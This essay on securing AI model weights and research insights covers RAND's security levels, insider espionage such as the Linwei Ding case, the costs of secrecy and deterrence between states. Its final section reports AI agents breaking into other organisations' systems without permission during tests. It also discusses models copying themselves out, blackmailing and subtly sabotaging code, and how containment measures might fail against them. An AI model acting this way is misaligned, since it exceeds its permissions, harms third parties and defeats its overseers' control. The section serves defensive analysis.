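In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky calls for enough security to protect a project's code and any information, including ideas, that would let someone recreate the code within about a year.

He describes four levels of security. At the "token" level, random people can't wander through the building. At the "improving" level, a member's little brother can't steal the work, because the project encrypts its files, separates its members into groups and has them sign confidentiality agreements. At the "adequate" level, a major government can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort. Everyone has passed checks like those for a government security clearance, and the code runs in a guarded, air-gapped server room. The "excellent" level is military-grade security.

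Yudkowsky finds it hard to see how a project could aim for the excellent level without doing more harm than good. Only something like an army can provide such protection, and the project would have to trust the army's commanders and their commitment to the common good. He also worries about how the attempt would affect people's thinking. His concern seems reasonable, because an organisation that can keep everyone else away from an AI system can also take control of it.

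The discussion that produced the server game began when a member of a small alignment project asked for advice. The project had a private GitHub repository, a private Slack group and light vetting of the people with access, which the member put at the token level. The project could reach the improving level fairly cheaply by encrypting its laptops, using confidentiality agreements and giving people access only to what they work on. The adequate level would require a guarded building and background investigations, which would probably cost more than the research.

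One reply advised the member to ignore the levels and start from who might attack and what they would want. This is good advice, because the levels mix results with measures. Guards and an air-gapped room don't protect a project whose members discuss the important parts on Slack. But the wording of the adequate level contains a useful attacker model. A project can meet that level even if a government could steal from it with an exceptional effort, so the level corresponds roughly to RAND's line between standard and top-priority state operations.

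### RAND's levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's work on protecting model weights to protecting ideas. They list 44 attack vectors in RAND's nine categories. Six are new, including questioning staff in casual conversation, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Spies, surveillance and physical access account for 25 of the 44, compared with 15 of the 38 for weights.

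Experts thought that even amateurs could use some attack vectors, such as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These succeed because of the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill. An AI assistant inside the company can also be a weak point if it can read every project and answers questions from people who aren't authorised to see the information.

The report then sets out five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to stop attackers with the same number on RAND's scale. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, along with the measures for protecting weights at the same level.

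| Level | Should stop | Some of the measures added for insights | Separation between projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private AI systems for internal tests, intrusion detection | None specified |
| ISL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Secure messaging, staff training, exit procedures for leavers | Informal sharing with those who need to know |
| ISL3 | Syndicates and insiders | Labelled documents, no personal devices, limits on copying and screenshots | Formal compartments with codewords and lists of members |
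| ISL4 | Most standard state operations | Air-gapped networks, soundproof rooms, strict travel rules | Encryption between compartments |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Government-style clearance, no remote work, living quarters on site | Separate staff and suppliers for the top compartments |

As with weights, RAND claims only that a system at the fifth level could plausibly stop most of these operations.

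Suppose a researcher discovers that repeating the hardest tenth of the training data near the end makes training 20 percent cheaper. At ISL1, the researcher might post this in a chat channel open to the whole company. At ISL2, the team tells only colleagues who need it and sends it only over encrypted channels. At ISL3, the company gives the discovery a codeword and lists who may know it, and those people read about it on company machines that restrict screenshots.

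At ISL4, the document stays on a network with no outside connection, and the company may require two people to be present when anyone opens it. The company can also set a canary trap by giving each reader a copy with a slightly different false detail, such as "tenth" in one and "eighth" in another, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. At ISL5, the people who know the secret work only in approved secure buildings, can't join another top compartment, and may have to live on site.

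The researcher still knows the sentence at every level, so the company gains mainly by reducing the number of people who know it. Suppose each person has an independent 0.5 percent chance of revealing it in a year. The chance of a leak within the year is then 63 percent if 200 people know it and about 5 percent if ten do. Over five years, the chance with ten people rises to 22 percent, but rivals may have found the same trick by then, in which case the company would lose little from a leak.

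Protecting weights relies more on technical controls than protecting ideas does. At the second level, a company can ban copies of the weights from laptops, and employees can't memorise a terabyte of numbers. Protecting ideas means controlling where staff travel, whom they meet and what they say. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore accept that a company might aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. This makes sense if rivals would soon discover most of the insights anyway. However, stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

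These levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts. They rated attacks on a yes-or-no scale, which the researchers converted to five points, so small differences in the scores mean little. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded, soundproof rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence services considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts may know of secret cases that justify the expense.

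### How insiders come to leak

The experts ranked human spying as the most important threat, and it often starts with recruitment. OpenAI trains its staff with a scenario in which a stranger with a child at a San Francisco playground makes small talk about work and turns out to be a spy (Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*). A few answers over several weeks may be enough, without the stranger ever asking for a document.

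Recruiters can also offer money or a better job. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reports that a member of the Saudi royal family often spoke with him and wanted him to join a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. According to a court filing, he had used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer pointed out that prosecutors hadn't accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

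Coercion works on people who would refuse a bribe. A spy may discover an affair or a debt and threaten to reveal it, or a government may pressure an employee's relatives back home. In placement, the spy applies for a job at the organisation, so there is no need to recruit an existing employee. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026).

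Many leaks happen without a spy, as when a researcher says too much in a conference talk or discusses a problem in a café near the office. People also change employers often in this industry, and someone who has promised not to take any files still remembers which experiments failed.

### Vetting, compartments and monitoring

Vetting works best against attackers who try to get their own people hired. A careful check of identity, education and former employers can expose an applicant with a fake persona, but it can't predict whether someone will accept a bribe three years later.

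The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to what they can access. At the lowest level, the company does basic checks and uses a standard confidentiality agreement. At the top two, it also interviews the applicant and their references. Monitoring intensifies with each level, and some restrictions at the upper levels continue after the person leaves. Only people at the fifth level may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they may not work there alone. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearance, but they doubt that it is strong enough.

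Compartmentalising insights helps regardless of an insider's motive, because employees can't reveal what they never learned. A spy who gets a job at an ISL4 company should have access to only one group of insights.

Two-person rules prevent one employee from exporting a file or changing an access list alone. They also make coercion harder, because the attacker has to threaten two people. They don't prevent an employee from revealing ideas in conversation outside work. RAND's fourth level also includes compulsory holidays, since an employee may find it difficult to hide unusual activity while a colleague is covering their job.

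Monitoring software flags unusual behaviour, such as large downloads, but spies are rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and its software flags 80 percent of spies and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag four spies and about 50 honest people. Investigators can check 54 people, but the company would do a lot of damage if it treated an alarm as proof.

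### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

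Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he told Google about neither. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as though he was at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence showed that Ding had taken the material, but not that he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed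 by two years of supervised release (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Vetting Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since his known contacts with Chinese companies began three years later. Restricting his access to separate compartments might have reduced what he could take. Monitoring had the best chance of catching him, because his uploads left a year of evidence. Google eventually detected and reported the copying, but prosecution doesn't recover the information. A colleague who had memorised the main ideas instead of uploading them would have left much less evidence.

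### Former intelligence officers at AI companies

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the American intelligence services for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. According to Constantin's summary of the report, OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

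Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, according to *Help wanted*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. A former CIA officer quoted in the report teaches executives to be wary of seemingly chance meetings at gyms and coffee shops. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, estimates that 90 percent of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive. A recruiter says security teams have no veto over what executives do.

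The hiring shows that the companies take spies seriously, but not that the new measures work. People who used to recruit agents should be good at recognising attempts to recruit staff. They may also bring habits of secrecy and ties to their former agencies, a mild version of Yudkowsky's worry about military-grade protection.

### What secrecy costs

Research slows down when people can't exchange ideas. A group of 50 researchers contains 1,225 pairs who could talk to each other, but dividing the group into five sealed compartments of ten leaves only 225. Most of the lost conversations would have been useless, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at ISL3 and to change how the whole organisation works at ISL4 and ISL5. They consider the ban on belonging to two top compartments especially difficult, because AI researchers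 often need to combine ideas from different fields.

Companies in a race have a strong reason to avoid these delays. The Indian Express reports that some OpenAI employees who raised security concerns concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, who left the company's research staff in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one person familiar with the matter said that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

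Strict vetting also shrinks the pool of potential staff. Some researchers will refuse to report their relationships or to ask permission to travel. Others won't qualify, because American security clearances normally require citizenship and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. Several officials in the Trump administration have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness, according to Mint's report on spies and AI companies.

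However, nationality is a poor test. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example come from a rival country, and that four of the five spies are among them. Dismissing all 1,000 would remove 996 honest people and leave one spy. Some of the 996 might then go to work for the rival. Ding's uploads and his undisclosed company were much better grounds for suspicion than his nationality. The concern has some basis, because a government can pressure its citizens' families, but compartments and two-person rules reduce that risk without singling anyone out.

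Secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. At ISL4, the company must review what its staff publish and post on social media. Outside researchers can't test a method they aren't allowed to read, and inside a compartment there may be only ten people who could notice that an experiment is dangerous. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards, but this helps only if someone learns enough to report a problem. Secrecy is particularly harmful for safety research, because a method for making AI systems safer does little good if other developers never hear of it.

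### What a small organisation can do

A small group should first decide what it needs to keep secret. Much alignment research is meant for publication, so stealing it a month early would do little harm. The group might need to protect only passwords, personal data, a few results that could help someone build something dangerous, and anything another organisation has shared in confidence.

Ordinary security measures are well worth the trouble against most attackers. In 2020, attackers who were probably mostly teenagers tricked a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates, among others. Better basic security could have stopped them or at least made the attack far harder. Even a group of five with no security department can install updates promptly, encrypt its laptops, use an end-to-end encrypted messaging service and protect its accounts with physical security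 keys. It should also remove people's access on the day they leave.

Moving everything to the group's own server is less clearly an improvement. It keeps the code away from GitHub's staff, but somebody has to maintain the server. A group without an experienced administrator is probably safer with GitHub than with a server that nobody has updated for months.

The group should also agree in advance when to tighten its security, because security is hard to add once everyone has got used to working without it. It might do so when it first hires someone none of the founders knows, or when it gets access to a company's unreleased model. At that point, it could limit each person's access to the information their work requires and pay for an outside security review. Even with these measures, it shouldn't expect to stop a state that makes a serious effort to break in.

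A group that studies AI policy may become a target because of what companies and officials tell it, even if its own work is public. It can ask to read sensitive documents on the owner's premises and take no copies, so that anyone who breaks into its computers won't find them.

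## How much protection capable attackers call for

A policy group can avoid storing sensitive documents by leaving them with their owner, but a company that builds leading AI models has to store the weights. No defence stops every attack, so the company has to decide how high a risk of theft it will accept, and for how long.

### A yearly risk of theft

In an online discussion of AI security, one participant called weights "state-proof" if a top-priority Chinese effort to steal them would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing for two years. The participant considered this standard roughly equivalent to SL5.

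Let *p* be the chance that the weights survive two years of such an effort. If the risk is constant, the chance of a theft within *t* years is:

1 − *p*^(*t*/2)

For one year, this gives about 11 percent if *p* is 80 percent and about 5 percent if *p* is 90 percent.

| Period | Chance of theft if *p* is 80% | Chance of theft if *p* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 7 months | 6.3% | 3.0% |
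| 1 year | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| 2 years | 20% | 10% |
| 5 years | 43% | 23% |

How much of this risk matters depends on how long a stolen model stays valuable. Lawfare reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading ones. After that, a thief could get a comparable model for free. The definition therefore allows a 2 to 6 percent chance of losing a model while it is still ahead, which seems tolerable for an ordinary commercial product.

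The prospect of open models catching up with a stolen model is less reassuring if the stolen model can do AI research. If it made research ten times faster, a thief with enough processors could do five years of research at the ordinary pace in six months. The thief might then stay ahead long after open models had caught up with the stolen one.

The definition also covers only one company. If three companies have similar models, a thief needs to steal only one of them. If each company has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping its weights for two years, the chance that at least one loses them is 49 percent.

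The risk is also unlikely to be constant. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that an attacker might get only one chance, because companies would tighten their security after a theft, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances. A state that expects only one chance has a reason to save its best methods for the most valuable model. The yearly average would then understate the risk to that model and overstate it for the others.

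### The case for starting years ahead

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo says that if American national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, wants the US government to develop the necessary tools now and decide later whether to use them. He points out that having the option doesn't in itself slow anybody down. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 standard for a similar reason. They want companies to be able to be ready before AI fully automates AI research.

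Nevo would begin with small pilot data centres that run models but don't train them. These could also host a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-sized centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

He gives two reasons why companies won't do enough on their own. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. And a company that spends heavily on security while its competitors don't will fall behind them.

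The long construction time is the best argument for this position. RAND expected some SL5 measures to take about five years to develop, and Arnold (2025) also says in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build. A company will replace its leading model several times in that period, so it can't wait for a dangerous model to appear before it starts building. SL3 is much quicker to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company could introduce within six to 12 months. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below that level, so they could close any remaining gap fairly soon.

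Whether the larger programme is worth its price depends on how much damage a theft would do. Suppose the programme costs $30 billion, there is a one-in-five chance that the country will need it, and if needed it lowers the chance of a theft from 80 percent to 20 percent. It then has a 12 percent chance of preventing a theft, so it pays for itself if a theft would do more than $250 billion of damage. It is hard to believe that stealing a model would do that much damage if open models will match it within seven months. It is much easier to believe if the model can automate AI research, so anyone who doubts that such a model is coming soon has little reason to support the programme.

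### The case that a determined state will get in

Another participant in the same discussion, who had worked in formal security, rejected the idea that weights could be made secure against states. This person thought that no set of measures could give a file that people are using an 80 percent chance of surviving a top-priority state operation for two years, and that the only sure protection was not to create the file. The participant also said that RAND's list left out a whole series of standard spying techniques.

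Companies would also refuse the measures that might help, such as full isolation and strict control of suppliers. The former practitioner had often told clients what high assurance required, and they usually refused, installed something far weaker and then treated it as equivalent. Someone who replied to the small alignment project's request for security advice was similarly pessimistic about targeted attacks by states, and suggested not having anything such an attacker would want.

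The criticism of companies is convincing, because the incentives Nevo describes would lead them to behave that way. The claim that nothing could work is harder to assess, because it rests on experience that outsiders can't check. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts think commercial products and today's best practices can't defend internet-connected systems against states. That is an argument against relying on internet-connected systems, but SL5 requires a network with no connection to the internet.

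In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses "security doomer", partly as a joke, for someone who thinks companies can't protect AI systems from states or that doing so would slow research too much. He calls this view reasonable, since an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once, and Stuxnet reportedly cost about $1 billion. But he thinks preventing theft is sometimes worth the trouble, and that weights are an especially good thing to protect. Weights are also large, which makes them slow to steal and supports his view.

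The pessimists also undervalue delay. Suppose a state would need three months to steal a company's weights today and twelve months if the company improved its security. The state succeeds either way, but if open models catch up after six months, it gains a three-month advantage in the first case and none in the second.

Delaying theft is worth less if the stolen model goes longer without an open equivalent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an international agreement against releasing the weights of models that are as good at virology as an expert. If governments kept to it, a stolen copy of such a model might have no open equivalent for many years. Even a company secured against state attackers would have a 23 to 43 percent chance of losing the weights within five years.

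A company that expects its model's weights to be stolen can still prepare. For example, if the model is good at hacking, the company could use it to fix important software before anyone steals it. The former practitioner preferred this kind of planning to stronger security, but doubted that companies would do it, because they would first have to accept that their own security would probably fail. Refusing to build the model is more reliable for one company, but it doesn't stop a competitor from building the same thing with worse security.

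### Speed and deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to secure AI projects against a superpower, which they say could take years of extreme focus. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send talent abroad, and the remaining researchers would have to move somewhere isolated. Secrecy slows research in other ways, as RAND's experts on protecting insights warned.

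They would therefore protect weights only against well-resourced terrorist groups and against employees who might publish the weights on principle. They worry more about a public leak than about theft by a superpower, because a leak cannot be undone and could give terrorists a model that helps them make biological weapons.

Mutual assured AI malfunction is a proposed form of deterrence between rival states. If one state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, or to lose control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and in the extreme case bomb it. Each state would hold back because it knows this. This resembles nuclear deterrence, except that the attack comes before the weapon exists.

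This kind of deterrence works only if states can see and reach each other's projects, so very strong security could undermine it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) recommends against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such protection to the missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972. They also say that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction.

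Hendrycks and Khoja answer several critics. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues objected that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing state would at least have to devote resources to protection, which would slow it down. David Abecassis warned that automated AI research could lead to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are for months to years. If Abecassis is right, sabotage would come too late, but a secure facility would help if it already existed.

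Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could suddenly widen the gap. That possibility strengthens their case for deterrence, but it also makes model weights more valuable to steal, which strengthens Nevo's case for protecting them. If the gap stays at a few months, there is less need for either sabotage or SL5.

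A government can also try to deter theft. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important of the possible security measures. Under this strategy, the United States would commit to responses such as sanctions if a state stole weights or sabotaged AI infrastructure. The strategy didn't reach the experts' top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for difficulty and how much others are already doing.

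If a model is worth $10 billion to a state that expects to be punished half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter theft. Gekker and colleagues say that the American government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it in public. The government might also find it awkward to punish attacks on American AI companies while claiming a right to sabotage other countries' projects.

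Better security could have side effects even without sabotage. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that a lead is worth more if nobody can steal it, which gives both sides more reason to race. This may be true, but the companies are already racing with security that states can probably defeat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a more hopeful effect. If the United States kept its lead through chip export controls and very strong protection of weights, it could control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while, without an international agreement. Keeping weights inside a known data centre would also make it easier to monitor every copy of a model under any agreement states did reach.

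### Who should act

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic would need more help from the government. According to Gupta, she mentioned classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Companies can't get either elsewhere, because most of the best state attacks never become public. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance.

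Anne Neuberger demands that the government require better security, which would address the other problem, competition. If every American company has to meet the same standard, none falls behind the others by meeting it, though all might lose ground to foreign rivals. RAND researchers who studied security rules for nuclear, chemical and health-care organisations found that a working system needs capable leadership and ways to check and enforce compliance, as well as clear requirements, which are all that a list of controls supplies.

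State involvement has its own risks. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Officials had some reason for concern, since unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to restricted models. But the ban also shut out defenders, because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality and so disabled both models worldwide. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues that this wasted time in which defenders could have used such models to fix American networks.

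*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how treating an issue as an existential threat lets fewer people make decisions, with less debate, disclosure and oversight. This is particularly relevant to Nevo's government-owned data centres. They might keep foreign spies out, but the companies and the public would have to trust the government that controls the sites. An agency that ran the most capable models in a sealed building could misuse them with little chance of anyone outside noticing.

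Sharing intelligence and requiring SL3 seem much less risky than state ownership and could begin straight away, but neither would stop a top-priority operation. A government that wants SL5 should decide who will oversee the facilities before it builds them, because outsiders will find it harder to demand oversight once the work is secret.

### When the attacker is the company's own model

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic's cases went back as far as April, but the company found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told them that Anthropic found the cases because it went looking, and that nobody knows how common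 such hacking is.

The reported damage was limited, but the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* warns that AI abilities are improving much faster than computer security and that companies will probably need years to contain their models reliably. The organisation, which Hendrycks directs, thinks more such cases may follow unless developers deliberately slow down. This forecast comes from an advocate of caution, but the time needed to build SL5 facilities is consistent with it.

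*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats a model as a kind of employee. The US government defines insider risk as the danger that someone with authorised access will use it to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition doesn't require malice, so it can cover a model that misunderstands its task as well as one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. According to Apollo Research's web version of the work, blackmail by a model may count as unauthorised disclosure, and a model that copies itself out may be committing theft of government or contractor property.

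Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against such a model overlap substantially with defences against states. The claim seems largely right for a model that tries to copy itself out. An air gap and a hardware limit on outgoing data work the same way whether a spy or the model sends the data. A rule that only signed programs may run near the weights also restricts both the spy and the model.

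The overlap is smaller for measures that depend on people. A company can't interview a model's former employers, and requiring two copies of the same model to approve an action may add little protection because both may share the same fault. The second reviewer has to be a person or a very different model.

Isolation also does little against sabotage. A company that automates its research will ask the model to write code, run experiments and perhaps check the security of the network it runs on. The model could introduce a subtle flaw into any of this work without sending anything outside, while a spy would have to get into the building to have similar opportunities. If the model writes the programs that staff sign, the signature proves only that somebody approved them. The compromised SolarWinds software also had a valid signature.

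A company guarding against its own model has some advantages that no employer has against a spy. It can record everything the model writes, run it again in the same situation, and test thousands of copies before giving any of them access. But the company runs the model far more often than any spy could act. If the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of attempting something harmful on each task, and the company gives it a million tasks a day, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 31 percent.

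Gekker and colleagues' experts gave fifth place for cost-effectiveness to studying how AI systems might attack the computers they run on. This work can start long before an SL5 facility is ready, and its results could still change the design. For example, the engineers might decide never to let the model write the software that enforces its own limits.
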